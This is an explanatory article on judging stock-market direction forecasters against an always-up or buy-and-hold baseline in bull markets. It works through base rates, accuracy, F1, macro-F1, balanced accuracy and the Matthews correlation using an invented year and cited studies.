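# Judging a market-trend predictor against buy-and-hold in a rising market

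## What a market-trend predictor claims and how its calls are counted

A market-trend predictor is a model or person that forecasts whether an asset's price will rise or fall over a fixed period, such as the next day, month or year. The asset is usually a stock index or a fund that tracks one.

Cowles (1933), in *Can Stock Market Forecasters Forecast?*, tested the record of William Peter Hamilton, whose editorials from 1902 to 1929 applied the Dow Theory, a set of rules for reading the market's direction from its past prices. The result looked like strong evidence against Hamilton. Brown, Goetzmann and Kumar (1998), in *The Dow Theory*, re-examined his record and concluded the opposite, that his calls had been profitable after adjusting for risk. Both studies examined the same editorials, so the disagreement lay in how to read and score them.

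A predictor is hardest to score in a bull run, a long stretch in which prices rise with only brief, infrequent falls. During one, a predictor that always forecasts "up" is right most of the time, and anyone who holds stocks does well. A predictor with no skill can therefore look both accurate and profitable.

### From a number to a call

An up-or-down forecast usually starts as a number. Chen (2026), in *A Statistical-Finance Benchmark for Same-Day Directional Stock Prediction*, compared several models on SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Three of the models (XGBoost, Random Forest and LightGBM, all of which combine many decision trees) forecast the day's closing price in dollars shortly after the market opened. Chen counted a forecast at or above the previous day's close as an up call and anything lower as a down call. Chen trained a fourth model, a logistic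 regression, on the direction itself.

Brou and Luger (2026), in *A new decomposition approach to modeling financial returns*, split each month's return on the US stock market into its sign and its size, then estimate the chance of a positive return given the size. They reason that turbulence persists from month to month and can shift the odds between gains and losses. *ChatGPT and DeepSeek* (2025) uses a language model to identify good and bad news in the Wall Street Journal, then forecasts the next month's market return from the share of good news. With ChatGPT, that share accounted for 1.37% of the variation in the following month's returns, a small but statistically significant amount. With DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, it showed no predictive power.

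Someone has to choose the threshold above which a predictor's score counts as an up call. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (Hand, Christen and Ziyad, 2024) describes the general procedure, in which a method gives each case a score and a threshold divides the scores into two classes. If a model puts the chance of a rise tomorrow at 55%, that is an up call with a threshold of 50% and a down call with a threshold of 60%. One model can therefore produce many different records, so an evaluator needs to know which threshold was used.

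An evaluator also needs to know whether every period received a call. Chen's XGBoost model predicted the right direction on 58.4% of 799 test days. Its accuracy was 72.7% on the 154 days when it forecast a move of at least 1%, and 100% on the five days when it forecast a move of at least 3%. Chen reports the number of days beside each percentage, and anyone who leaves days out of a score should do the same.

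Definitions of "up" also differ. Chen counts a day as up if the fund closes at or above its previous close. Henriksson and Merton (1981), in *On Market Timing and Investment Performance Part II*, use a stricter definition, which requires the market to return more than a riskless security over the same period. If stocks gain 0.2% in a month and Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the US government, return 0.4%, the month is up under a rule like Chen's but down under Henriksson and Merton's. Both definitions are reasonable, but they give different shares of up periods, so a predictor's score under one is a poor guide to its score under the other.

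### Buy-and-hold and market timing

A forecast earns or loses money only when someone trades on it. FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, describes market timing in *What Is Market Timing?* as moving money in and out of the market, or between investments, to profit from price movements the investor expects soon. In the simplest version, the investor holds stocks when the forecast is up and cash when it is down. The aim is to earn more than buying and holding an index would.

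Buy-and-hold means buying at the start of the test and holding to the end, regardless of forecasts. This is equivalent to predicting a rise in every period, and that always-up forecast is the benchmark for every trend predictor in a rising market. Henriksson and Merton compare a forecaster who always predicts a rise to a stopped clock.

They also separate two skills that a fund manager may have. One, which they call microforecasting, is picking individual stocks that will do better than stocks in general. The other, macroforecasting or market timing, is judging when stocks as a whole will do better than fixed-income securities. Their timer forecasts whether stocks or fixed-income securities will do better, but not by how much.

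The yearly version of the problem comes from a 1975 study by the economist William Sharpe, which *The Odds of Profitable Market Timing* (2021) updates. Sharpe imagined a manager who decides at the start of each year whether to hold stocks or cash and pays 2% of the portfolio in commissions at every switch. A good year is one in which stocks beat cash, and a bad year is the reverse. Sharpe's data ran from 1929 to 1972, giving 44 yearly calls. A daily model makes that many calls in about two months of trading.

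Timing the market has drawbacks that holding avoids. FINRA lists extra transaction costs, tax due on gains at each sale, and the danger of selling in a sharp fall and missing the recovery, since some of the best trading days come in volatile periods. In *Quant-Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do trading research, a program from an AI model called Astra traded on 2024 prices. It bought stocks only if the median stock had gained over both the previous five and the previous twenty sessions, and otherwise held cash, which it did on 75% of trading days. The program avoided a steep fall early in the year but also missed most of the rebound. It ended 2024 with 1.107 for every 1.00 at the start, while an equal holding of every stock in the market would have ended with 1.170 before costs.

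Before judging whether the financial result of 1.107 reflects skill, caution or luck, we can ask the simpler question of how often the forecasts were right, and on which kinds of day.

### The two-by-two table

With two possible calls and two possible outcomes, every period falls into one of four boxes. Statisticians call the table of these boxes a confusion matrix. The letters stand for numbers of periods.

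| | Market rose | Market fell |
|---|---|---|
| Up call | a (right) | b (wrong) |
| Down call | c (wrong) | d (right) |

Some authors swap the rows and columns, so it helps to check the labels first. Many also name the boxes by treating one class as "positive". If up is positive, a counts the true positives, b the false positives, c the false negatives and d the true negatives. If down is positive, a and d swap names, as do b and c. The choice is obvious in fraud detection or medicine, where people are looking for the fraud or the illness, but it is arbitrary in a market, so plain descriptions such as "a down day with an up call" cause less confusion.

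The number of periods that rose (a + c) and the number that fell (b + d) depend only on the market. These totals are the same for every forecaster on the same test, as Hand and colleagues point out, so only two of the four counts can vary independently. If we know how many rising periods and how many falling periods a model called correctly, we can find the other two counts by subtraction.

Accuracy is the share of all calls that turned out right:

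Accuracy = (a + d) / (a + b + c + d)

Accuracy is by far the most popular measure, often reported as its complement, the error rate. Hand and colleagues cite a review of classification studies in which about 97% of the reported results were error rates. They object that if 99% of cases belong to one class, a person can reach an error rate of 1% without a classifier by putting every case in that class.

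Precision, recall and F1 each measure one class at a time, either up or down. For the up class, precision is the share of days with an up call on which the market rose, and recall is the share of days the market rose that had an up call. F1 combines precision and recall into a single number between 0 and 1.

| | For up | For down |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | a / (a + b) | d / (c + d) |
| Recall | a / (a + c) | d / (b + d) |
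| F1 | 2a / (2a + b + c) | 2d / (2d + b + c) |

Chen's XGBoost model had much higher precision than recall for up days. Of the 799 test days, 420 closed up. Chen's percentages imply that the model made 276 up calls, of which 182 were correct. Its precision, the share of its up calls that were correct, was therefore 182/276, or 65.9%. Its recall, the share of up days that it called up, was 182/420, or 43.3%.

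The gap can be far wider when one class is rare. Hand and colleagues describe a fraud detector that correctly classifies 99% of fraudulent transactions and 99% of legitimate ones, when one transaction in a thousand is fraudulent. Among 100,000 transactions, it flags 99 of the 100 frauds and 999 of the 99,900 legitimate transactions. Recall for fraud is 99% but precision is 9%, so a bank that acted on the flags would spend most of its effort on innocent customers. Falling days in a bull run are nowhere near as rare as fraud, but the same mechanism affects down calls more than up calls.

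F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is to say

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the smaller of the two. A precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.5 but an F1 of 0.18. *F* (Hand, 2020), a paper on how to interpret the measure, notes that F1 is zero whenever either precision or recall is zero. It also reports that some researchers doubt whether two such different quantities should be combined at all, or combined in this way. The F1 for up calls does not directly include d, the number of correct down calls, so an evaluator who reports only that figure does not show how well the model predicts down moves.

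Precision is also undefined for any call a forecaster never makes. The always-up forecast makes no down calls, so its precision for down is zero divided by zero. Hand and colleagues warn that such cases can crash software or, worse, produce a misleading value that nobody notices. F1 can still be calculated directly from the counts, which gives the always-up forecast an F1 of zero for down.

Recall has other names in finance and medicine. Henriksson and Merton write p₁ for the probability of a correct forecast given that stocks failed to beat the riskless return, which is the recall of down, and p₂ for the probability given that stocks did beat it, which is the recall of up. In medicine, with up as the positive class, the recall of down would be called specificity and the recall of up sensitivity.

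None of these measures accounts for the size of a market move. A fall of 0.1% and a fall of 5% each add one to the same count, although only the second does an investor much harm. Henriksson and Merton assume that the chance of a correct forecast depends on whether stocks or riskless securities return more, but not on the size of the difference. That may not hold for real forecasters, and a model that is right on most days can still lose money if it is wrong on the days with large moves.

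### One year, three forecasters

An invented year of 250 trading days makes the measures easier to compare. The market rises on 150 days, by 0.8% on average, and falls on the other 100, by 0.7% on average, which makes it a very strong year even though two days in five are down days. Three forecasters each make one call per day. The always-up forecast predicts a rise every day. Model A makes 220 up calls and 30 down calls, with the down calls scattered through the year. Model B makes 150 up calls and 100 down calls, the same numbers as the market's up and down days.

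| | Up days, up call (right) | Up days, down call (missed) | Down days, down call (right) | Down days, up call (missed) | Right in all | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-up | 150 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 150 | 60% |
| Model A | 135 | 15 | 15 | 85 | 150 | 60% |
| Model B | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 150 | 60% |

For example, Model A made 30 down calls, 15 on days when the market fell and 15 on days when it rose, so its precision for down is 15/30, or 50%. The market fell on 100 days in total, so the model's recall for down is 15/100, or 15%.

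The last column shows that all three forecasters have the same accuracy, 60%, although they get different numbers of up days and down days right. Accuracy depends only on the total number of right calls, and in this year 101 different combinations of right up calls and right down calls add up to 150. They range from the always-up forecast, which gets all 150 up days right and all 100 down days wrong, to a forecaster that gets all 100 down days right but only 50 of the up days.

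The market rose on 60 percent of days, so 60 percent accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. An investor who followed the calls would have held stocks on all 250 days with the always-up forecast, on 220 with Model A and on 150 with Model B, with very different results for the year. The always-up forecast contains no information about tomorrow, because it makes the same call every day. The remaining question is whether the calls of Model A or Model B contain any.

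## Setting the accuracy that a forecast has to beat

Model A and Model B were both 60% accurate. To judge that result, an evaluator needs to know how accurate a forecaster with no knowledge of the market would have been on the same days. The evaluator first defines "up" and counts how often it happened to get the base rate, p, then uses p to calculate how accurate a forecast can be without skill.

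### What counts as up

The index level reported in the news usually leaves out dividends, while a total return includes them. E*TRADE's *What happens after down years?* counts 64 up years and 30 down years for the S&P 500 from 1928 to 2021 on prices alone, so p is 68%. A Wealth of Common Sense's *The Ups and the Downs of the Stock Market* (2026) counts 73 up years in the 99 years to 2026, provided the gains of early 2026 hold. Its average return of 10% a year suggests that it includes dividends. Without 2022 to 2026, four of which were up years, its count is 69 of the 94 years to 2021, or 73%. If both counts use the same index, dividends turned five losing years into winning ones.

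A share's price tends to drop by about the size of the dividend on the first day that new buyers no longer receive it, so raw prices show a fall even though the shareholder has lost nothing. Data suppliers therefore publish prices adjusted for dividends and share splits. Cheung (2026), in *When Directional Accuracy Lies*, uses adjusted closing prices to test a forecasting model on American stocks, and *Opening-Price Shortcut in Stock Prediction* (2026) does the same for four public stock datasets.

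Hellström (1999), in *Data Snooping in the Stock Market*, reports that more than 20% of daily returns in typical stock data can be zero. Chen counts an unchanged close as up, which would add all of those days to the base rate. Hellström leaves zero returns out of both the forecasts and the outcomes, because any rule for scoring them would favour one direction. Without them, Swedish stocks on average rose on between 50% and 51% of days. An index fund seldom closes exactly unchanged, so the two rules give it nearly the same base rate, but for a thinly traded share the rates can differ widely.

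Some evaluators drop small moves as well. *Opening-Price Shortcut* omits days on which the price moved by less than 0.3%. *Hindsight Preference Optimization for Financial Time Series Advisory* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained an AI model to read price charts and forecast the next five trading days for Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Alphabet and Microsoft. It tested the model on 365 such windows from 2017 and set aside the 130 with moves of less than 1% as ambiguous. Of the other 235, 160 were up, so always forecasting a rise would have scored 68.1%. The model scored 57.9%, the best result among the models compared. That score also covers only weeks that no investor could have picked in advance, because nobody knows at the start of a week whether the price will end it within 1% of where it began.

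Keeping the small moves as a third class avoids that problem, but the base rates can then shift sharply. *UQ-LOB* (2026) forecasts whether cryptocurrency prices will rise, fall or stay flat over 5, 10 and 15 seconds. In its Dogecoin training data, the flat share drops from 26% to 21% to 18% as the horizon lengthens, because prices have more time to leave the band. For Bitcoin at 5 seconds, the flat share is about 70% in the training data but only 27% in the test data. A base rate taken from the training data would give the wrong accuracy to beat, so the evaluator should calculate p from the test cases, using the same label rule as the model.

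Cheung notes that the study's choice of stocks also inflates the base rate. The study follows today's NASDAQ-100 and S&P 500 companies back to 2005. Companies that shrank or failed along the way are missing, so the remaining stocks rose more often than the ones an investor would have held at the time.

### How a longer horizon tilts the labels

Changing the horizon usually moves p further than any of these choices. Suppose an asset has an expected return of μ a year and a volatility of σ, which is the standard deviation of its yearly returns. Suppose also that its returns follow a normal distribution and are independent from one period to the next. Over h years the expected return adds up to μh. The standard deviation grows more slowly, to σ√h, because good and bad surprises partly cancel out. The asset ends higher unless the surprise is worse than −μh, which lies μh / (σ√h) standard deviations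 below the mean. The chance of a rise is therefore

p = Φ(μ√h / σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies less than x standard deviations above its mean. The table gives p for two markets, with 250 trading days to the year.

| Horizon | Ordinary market (10% return, 16% volatility) | Steep bull run (25% return, 12% volatility) |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 52% | 55% |
| One month | 57% | 73% |
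| Half a year | 67% | 93% |
| One year | 73% | 98% |

Returns of 25% do occur. RBC Wealth Management's *S&P 500 Stats... A Lot of “Bull”* gives total returns for the index of 26.3% in 2023, 25.0% in 2024 and 17.9% in 2025. In the steep market, someone with no skill who always predicts a rise is right 98% of the time over the next year and 55% of the time over the next day. The invented year, with 60% up days, is steeper than either column to keep the arithmetic simple.

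If "up" means beating cash, as Henriksson and Merton define it, μ in the formula becomes the return above cash. With cash paying 4% a year, p in the ordinary market falls from 73% to 65% over a year, from 57% to 54% over a month, and by less than a percentage point over a day. A neutral band that excludes months with moves of less than 1% raises the monthly p from 57% to 58%, because with a positive expected return the odds favour a gain over a loss of the same size, and more strongly for larger moves.

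An early version of Cheung's model, which adapted Google's general-purpose forecasting model TimesFM to stock prices, appeared to get the direction right about 80% of the time, but that result ignored the forecast horizon and came from only about 45 test cases. Cheung then recreated the conditions, training the model on the rising market from 2014 and testing it on 2024 to 2026. Over 128 trading days, about half a year, the model was right 62.6% of the time, compared with 70.4% for always predicting a rise.

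In the same test, always-up scored 68.4% at 8 days but about 63% at 32 and 64 days, whereas under the formula p rises steadily with the horizon. Stocks tend to rise and fall together, so a two-year test on hundreds of them has far fewer independent outcomes than it appears to, and one good or bad stretch can move p by several points. The formula is useful for anticipating the base rate, but it cannot replace counting how often prices rose in the test period.

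The formula also assumes that volatility never changes. Real volatility does change, and partly predictably, because calm months tend to follow calm months and turbulent months tend to follow turbulent ones. Christoffersen and Diebold (2001), in *Financial Asset Returns, Market Timing, and Volatility Dynamics*, showed that if the expected return stays constant and positive, the chance of a rise in the coming period drops whenever volatility goes up. That chance is Φ(μ/σ), where μ and σ are now the expected return and volatility for that period. With an expected return of 10% a year, a month has a 61% chance of ending higher if volatility is 10% a year, and a 54% chance if it is 30%.

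The direction of the market is then partly predictable, even though the expected return is the same in both months. Christoffersen and Diebold conclude that someone can forecast direction even if the market is efficient in the sense that past returns don't help forecast the size of future ones. The effect depends on an expected return well above zero and on predictable volatility, but the expected return is tiny over a day and volatility is hard to predict over a year. In their simulations, the link between the forecast chance of a rise and the actual direction was strongest at two to three months. A later version, *Financial Asset Returns, Direction-of-Change Forecasting, and Volatility Dynamics* (Christoffersen and Diebold, 2003), reports the same pattern in actual US stock returns.

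They also show that a lopsided distribution of returns changes the base rate. When large falls are more common than large rises, the market has to rise more often to reach the same average. By their approximation, a skewness of −0.5, a moderate tilt towards large falls, increases the chance of a rise from 50% to about 53% even if the expected return is zero. Real base rates can therefore be higher than those in the table.

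### What a forecast with no skill scores

A no-skill forecast calls "up" with a fixed probability q, whatever is about to happen. It can be right by calling up before a rise, which has probability pq, or by calling down before a fall, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − q). Its expected accuracy is the sum:

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − p) + q(2p − 1)

The right-hand side is linear in q, with slope 2p − 1. When p is above one half, the slope is positive, so expected accuracy rises with the share of up calls and reaches its maximum, p, when the forecast always calls up (q = 1). A fair coin (q = 0.5) has an expected accuracy of 50% whatever the market does. If p is 60%, a forecast that calls up 70% of the time scores 54% on average, and one that calls up 90% of the time scores 58%.

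Many people still make the mistake of comparing a forecast with a fair coin. Valeriy Zakamulin, a finance professor at the University of Agder in Norway, illustrates the problem in a 2019 article for the asset manager Alpha Architect. He tests whether consumer prices can predict the stock market, using a rule that buys stocks if the US consumer price index rose over the month and sells if it did not. From January 1960 to December 2018, the rule was right 57% of the time.

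To check for luck, he simulated a fair coin over the same months 1,000 times. The coin was right 56% of the time in its best run and 44% in its worst. The rule beat all 1,000 runs, so the test seems to show almost for certain that consumer prices predict stock returns.

However, the market rose in 62% of those months, and consumer prices rose in 88% of them. A no-skill forecast that calls up 88% of the time has an expected accuracy of 0.62 × 0.88 + 0.38 × 0.12, or about 59%. The rule's 57% is below both that and buy-and-hold's 62%. The simulation correctly showed that a fair coin does not reach 57% in 1,000 tries. But a fair coin calls up only half the time, so the rule could beat it just by giving more buy signals in a rising market.

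Zakamulin's percentages also imply that most of the sell signals were wrong. The market rose in 62% of months, and the rule signaled buy in 88% of months and was right in 57%, so the market must have risen in about seven out of ten of the months with a sell signal. It therefore rose more often after a sell signal than in an average month, and the rule would have been more accurate if it had always signaled buy.

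He also compares the two strategies on their Sharpe ratio, a measure of return per unit of risk. Gundersen (2022), in *The Sharpe Ratio*, traces it to a 1966 paper by William Sharpe, the economist who later ran the 1975 study of market timing. McIlroy, in *Sharpe Ratio*, gives the formula:

Sharpe ratio = (return − riskless return) / standard deviation of returns

A portfolio that returns 10% a year with a volatility of 16%, while cash pays 4%, has a Sharpe ratio of 6/16, or 0.375. An investor who always keeps half the money in cash and half in this portfolio earns 3% above cash with a volatility of 8%, so the ratio is still 0.375. A cautious investor and a bold one who hold the same stocks therefore get the same ratio. Unexpected gains count as risk just as unexpected losses do, because both raise the standard deviation.

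In Zakamulin's data, buy-and-hold had a Sharpe ratio of 0.42 and the consumer-price rule had 0.31. Part of that gap comes from moving in and out of the market. A strategy that holds stocks in a random 88% of months has about 12% less return above cash but only about 6% less volatility, so its expected Sharpe ratio is about 0.39. The rule's ratio is lower still, which fits with its poor choice of months to sit out.

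The base rate also depends on the Sharpe ratio of holding the market, which is μ/σ in the formula for p when μ is the return above cash. If returns are normal and independent, a ratio of 0.42 gives stocks a 66% chance of beating cash over a year.

Zakamulin discusses two ways to remove the market's upward trend from the comparison. The trading author David Aronson suggested detrending the data by subtracting the average return from every period, which leaves the market with no drift. Zakamulin objects that a strategy may give different signals on detrended data than on the original data. This is a problem for a rule based on past stock prices, but it would not affect the consumer-price rule, which doesn't use stock prices. Zakamulin prefers to keep the original data and compare the strategy's accuracy with that of buy-and-hold.

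### Other simple baselines

Chen's benchmark for the S&P 500 fund SPY sets four models beside three simple rules on the last 800 trading days to March 2024.

| Forecast | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 71.09% |
| Random Forest | 61.20% |
| XGBoost | 58.45% |
| LightGBM | 52.82% |
| Always-up | 52.57% |
| Repeat yesterday's direction | 50.25% |
| Random calls | 49.94% |

All four models beat a coin flip, but LightGBM beats the always-up forecast by only a quarter of a point. Repeating yesterday's direction does worse than always-up. If one day's direction has nothing to do with the next, this rule is a no-skill forecast with q = p and an expected accuracy of p² + (1 − p)². With p at 52.57%, that is 50.1%, close to the 50.25% Chen found. In a bull run, then, a model can beat this rule just by predicting up more often. Christoffersen and Diebold add that repeating the last direction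 is a poor way to look for predictability, because direction can be quite predictable from volatility even when it has little connection with the previous direction.

A moving-average rule predicts a rise when the latest price is above its average over, say, the past 200 days. The rule is harder to beat in a bull run, because a steadily rising price stays above its average and the rule rarely predicts a fall. Many complicated models learn roughly the same pattern, that a recent trend will continue, so comparing them with the rule shows whether the complexity added anything. Cheung includes a similar check, a straight-line fit that forecasts the next return from the last one.

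The right baselines also depend on what data the model uses. When Chen's models make their forecasts, part of the move from the previous close has already happened overnight. If the fund opens 1% higher, it will probably close higher too, and a rule that copies the direction of the opening would often be right. Chen's three simple rules do not include this one, so the logistic regression's lead of 18.5 points over always-up may come largely from using the opening price. *Opening-Price Shortcut* measures how often a model's forecast matches the direction of the opening, alongside its accuracy.

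The most specific baseline is a random guesser that predicts "up" as often as the model does. With p at 60%, the no-skill formula gives these results for the three forecasters in the example year.

| Forecaster | Share of up calls (q) | Right calls expected from a matched coin | Actual right calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-up | 100% | 150 | 150 |
| Model A | 88% | 144 | 150 |
| Model B | 60% | 130 | 150 |

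Model B gets 20 more calls right than its matched coin, Model A gets six more, and the always-up forecast gets the same number right as its coin. Neither model beats the always-up forecast. An investor deciding whether to follow a model's calls needs the comparison with always-up. The matched coin is the comparison a researcher needs to test whether the calls are related to the market at all.

There are several ways to report the comparison with always-up. Cheung subtracts the always-up score from the model's score on the same test cases and calls the result excess accuracy. In a fuller test, over three successive periods from 2020 to 2026, the model's excess accuracy stayed close to zero at horizons of up to 64 days. At 128 days it was −8.1 points on NASDAQ-100 stocks and −1.7 points on S&P 500 stocks. Hellström divides the model's score by the always-up score, so a value above 1 means the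 model did better, and recommends giving the figures for each year as well as for the whole test. *S&P 500 Stock Price Prediction Using Technical, Fundamental and Text Data* (2021) lists the accuracy, the share of rises in the test set and the gain over always-up side by side, for its own model and those of earlier authors.

An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the market rose. Quantpedia's *Is Machine Learning Better in Prediction of Direction or Value?* summarises a study by Cheng, Shang and Zhao, who forecast stock returns above cash from 26 economic and market indicators. Their Random Forest model scored 61.31% when they trained it on the direction of the return and 58.78% when they trained it on the size. The difference supports their case for predicting direction, since both versions were tested on the same market. But 61.31% is a good score only if stocks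 beat cash less often than that in their test. If they did so 62% of the time, the share Zakamulin reports for rising months, both versions would score lower than always predicting that stocks would beat cash.

### What it takes to beat the majority rate

The majority rate is the larger of p and 1 − p. It is the accuracy of the better of the two constant forecasts, always-up and always-down, on the test. In a bull run, always-up is the better one. If a model beats the majority rate, its calls must have been related to the outcomes in the test. You can prove this with algebra from the two-by-two table.

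The model makes a + d right calls, an always-up forecast makes a + c, and an always-down forecast makes b + d. If the model beats always-up, then d is larger than c, so more than half of its down calls were right. If it also beats always-down, then a is larger than b, so more than half of its up calls were right. The market therefore rose more than half the time after an up call and less than half the time after a down call. If the calls had been unrelated to the outcomes, it would have risen equally often after both.

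Hellström recommends requiring a hit rate above 50% for up calls and down calls separately, to guard against the effect of long trends. By the proof, this is the same test as beating both constant forecasts. In a short record, a predictor can pass this test by luck alone.

A model's predictions can also be informative without beating the majority rate, as Model B's are. The market rose on 100 of the 150 days when Model B predicted a rise (67%) and on 50 of the 100 days when it predicted a fall (50%). Knowing its prediction was therefore more informative about the day ahead than knowing only that the market rises 60% of the time. Its accuracy is still 60%, the same as always predicting a rise, because its 50 correct predictions of a fall are offset by 50 wrong ones.

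A model beats always-up on accuracy only if more than half of its down calls are right, however rare falls are. In the example year, the market falls on 40% of days, so always-up is right 60% of the time. A model that made 100 down calls and got 45 right would have picked days with a higher than average chance of a fall, but it would be right on only 140 of 250 days, or 56%. The requirement is much harder to meet at long horizons. In the steep bull run of the earlier table, the market falls in only 2% of years. If 30% of a forecaster's down calls were followed by a fall, falls would be 15 times as common after those calls as in an average year, but the forecaster would still be less accurate than always-up.

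If returns are symmetric, a forecast based on the volatility effect that Christoffersen and Diebold describe cannot be more accurate than always predicting a rise. The chance of a rise varies from 54% in turbulent markets to 61% in calm ones, but it never drops below one half, so the best call is "up" every month. An investor could still use the difference by holding less stock in turbulent months, but reducing each forecast to "up" or "down" discards it.

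## Scoring up calls and down calls separately

Model B has the same accuracy as a forecaster that calls "up" every day, even though the market fell more often after Model B's down calls than after its up calls. Scoring each direction separately shows this difference. The usual way is to calculate F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, once for up and once for down. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two.

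### F1 in the example year

F1 for up is 2a / (2a + b + c). Model A made 135 right up calls (a) and 100 wrong calls (b + c), so its F1 for up is 270/370, or 0.730. It made 15 right down calls (d), so its F1 for down is 30/130, or 0.231.

| | F1 for up | F1 for down | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-up | 0.750 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Model A | 0.730 | 0.231 | 0.480 |
| Model B | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.583 |

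An evaluator who reported only F1 for up would rank the always-up forecast first and Model B last, because the formula does not include d, the number of right down calls. All three forecasters made 100 wrong calls, so their F1 for up is 2a / (2a + 100), which depends only on a, the number of right up calls. A forecaster that traded one right down call for one more right up call would keep the same accuracy and raise its F1 for up.

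Showalter and Gropp (2019), in *Validating Weak-form Market Efficiency in United States Stock Markets*, note that F1 puts "excess emphasis on upward price movement". Wimmer and Rekabsaz (2023), in *Leveraging Vision-Language Models for Granular Market Change Prediction*, found that always predicting a rise in hourly data for the German share index had an F1 of 0.73, higher than that of any model they trained on their main label.

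Reporting only F1 for down is no safer. A forecaster that predicts "down" every day gets all 100 falls right and all 150 rises wrong, so its F1 for down is 200/350, or 0.571, which is higher than Model B's 0.500. Each constant forecast beats Model B on F1 for its own direction, so an evaluator needs both figures to detect it.

### What F1 comes to without skill

If the market rises on a share p of days, a no-skill forecast that calls "up" on a share q of them makes right up calls on pq of all days, on average. The denominator of F1 for up, 2a + b + c, is the number of up calls plus the number of up days, or q + p as a share of all days. The same steps work for down, with 1 − p and 1 − q:

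F1 for up = 2pq / (p + q)

F1 for down = 2(1 − p)(1 − q) / ((1 − p) + (1 − q))

Van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *The Dutch Draw*, prove that the formula gives the exact average F1 for a forecaster that makes a fixed number of positive calls on randomly chosen cases. If the number of up calls also varies by chance, as with coin flips, the formula is still a close approximation over 250 days.

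For the always-up forecast, q is 1 and F1 for up calls is 2p / (1 + p). This gives 0.75 when the market rises 60% of the time and 0.82 when it rises 70% of the time. Over one-year horizons in the steep bull run described earlier, where p is 98%, it gives 0.99. An F1 of 0.8 for up calls can therefore be good or worthless, depending on p.

Van de Bijl and colleagues also show that F1 for the positive class rises with q, so a forecaster without skill scores best by making every call positive. They treat that score as the minimum any model should beat. When they tested five standard methods on data from heart patients, a decision tree and k-nearest neighbours scored below it.

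Macro-F1 has a ceiling for forecasts without skill. Each of the two F1 formulas is a harmonic mean, of p and q for up and of 1 − p and 1 − q for down. A harmonic mean is never larger than the ordinary average of the same two numbers. Adding the ordinary averages gives

(p + q)/2 + ((1 − p) + (1 − q))/2 = 1

so the two F1 scores add up to at most 1, and macro-F1 is at most 0.5. The harmonic and ordinary means are equal only when the two numbers are equal, so a no-skill forecast reaches 0.5 only if it calls "up" exactly as often as the market rises. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, proves the general version, in which the ceiling is 1/n for n classes.

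For the year with p at 60%, the formulas give these values:

| Forecaster | Share of up calls (q) | Macro-F1 with no skill at that q | Actual macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-up | 100% | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Model A | 88% | 0.449 | 0.480 |
| Model B | 60% | 0.500 | 0.583 |

Model A's 0.480 is higher than the 0.449 that a random forecaster would score if it also called "down" on only 12% of days. The 0.031 difference comes from six more right calls, which could easily be luck. A fair coin would average 0.495 in the same year, but it calls "down" on half the days, which raises its F1 for down without any skill. Model A's score being below the coin's, or below 0.5, is therefore not evidence that the model is worse than guessing.

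Randomly switching 40% of the always-up forecast's calls to "down" raises its macro-F1 from 0.375 to the ceiling of 0.5, but it adds no information and lowers accuracy from 60% to 52%. A developer who reports that a new version of a model improved macro-F1 from 0.38 to 0.49 may have done no more than this. Comparing the share of up calls in each version would reveal it.

### Weighted F1, balanced accuracy and the Matthews correlation

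Macro-F1 is one of several ways to put both directions into a single number. The table gives three others for the same year.

| | Always-up | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 0.375 | 0.480 | 0.583 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.450 | 0.530 | 0.600 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.500 | 0.525 | 0.583 |
| Matthews correlation | undefined | 0.075 | 0.167 |

Weighted F1 averages the two F1 scores in proportion to the number of days in each class. In the example year, the up score counts for 60% and the down score for 40%. Its advantage is that it reflects the mix of days that actually occurred. In a rising market, however, it brings back the bias toward up calls that the separate scores removed. If the market rises in 93% of periods, the always-up forecast has a weighted F1 of 0.90 and a macro-F1 of 0.48.

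Opitz compares weighted F1 with accuracy and finds no clear reason to prefer weighted F1. He also proves that an additional wrong call can raise it, which should not happen. In the example year, adding one more rising day on which the otherwise always-up forecaster wrongly calls "down" raises its weighted F1 from 0.4500 to 0.4501, because the extra rise puts slightly more weight on the up class.

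**Balanced accuracy** is the average of the two recalls. Model A called 90% of up days and 15% of down days correctly, so its balanced accuracy is 52.5%. A no-skill forecast has a recall of q for up days and 1 − q for down days, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5 for any p and q. A balanced accuracy above 0.5 means the two recalls add up to more than 1, the condition Henriksson and Merton use in their test of market timing.

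Opitz explains the measure with a bookmaker who offers fair odds. In a market that rises on 60% of days, a fair bookmaker pays back 1.67 for each 1.00 staked on a correct bet that the market will rise, and 2.50 for each 1.00 staked on a correct bet that it will fall. Someone who staked 1.00 a day on the always-up forecast would end the year even. The same daily stake would gain 12.50 following Model A and 41.67 following Model B. These gains are unrelated to stock market profits, but they show that the measure gives more credit for correctly calling a fall because falls are less common.

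Each recall uses only days of one kind, so a change in the base rate affects neither, provided the forecaster stays as good at recognising each kind of day. An evaluator can therefore compare tests from different markets. For the same reason, balanced accuracy can miss a serious weakness. *The MCC-F1 curve* (2020) criticises balanced accuracy for not detecting low precision, and *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (2021) notes that class rates that don't depend on the base rate give only a partial view.

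A forecaster with Model B's recalls, two-thirds for up and one half for down, would still have a balanced accuracy of 0.583 in a market that rises in 93% of periods. But because falls are so rare, only 10% of the forecaster's down calls would be right, compared with 50% in the example year. An investor who sold on those calls would be selling before a rise nine times out of ten.

The Matthews correlation coefficient, often shortened to MCC, takes precision into account as well. Write 1 for each up call and each up day, and 0 for each down call and each down day. The coefficient is the ordinary correlation between the two columns of numbers:

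MCC = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

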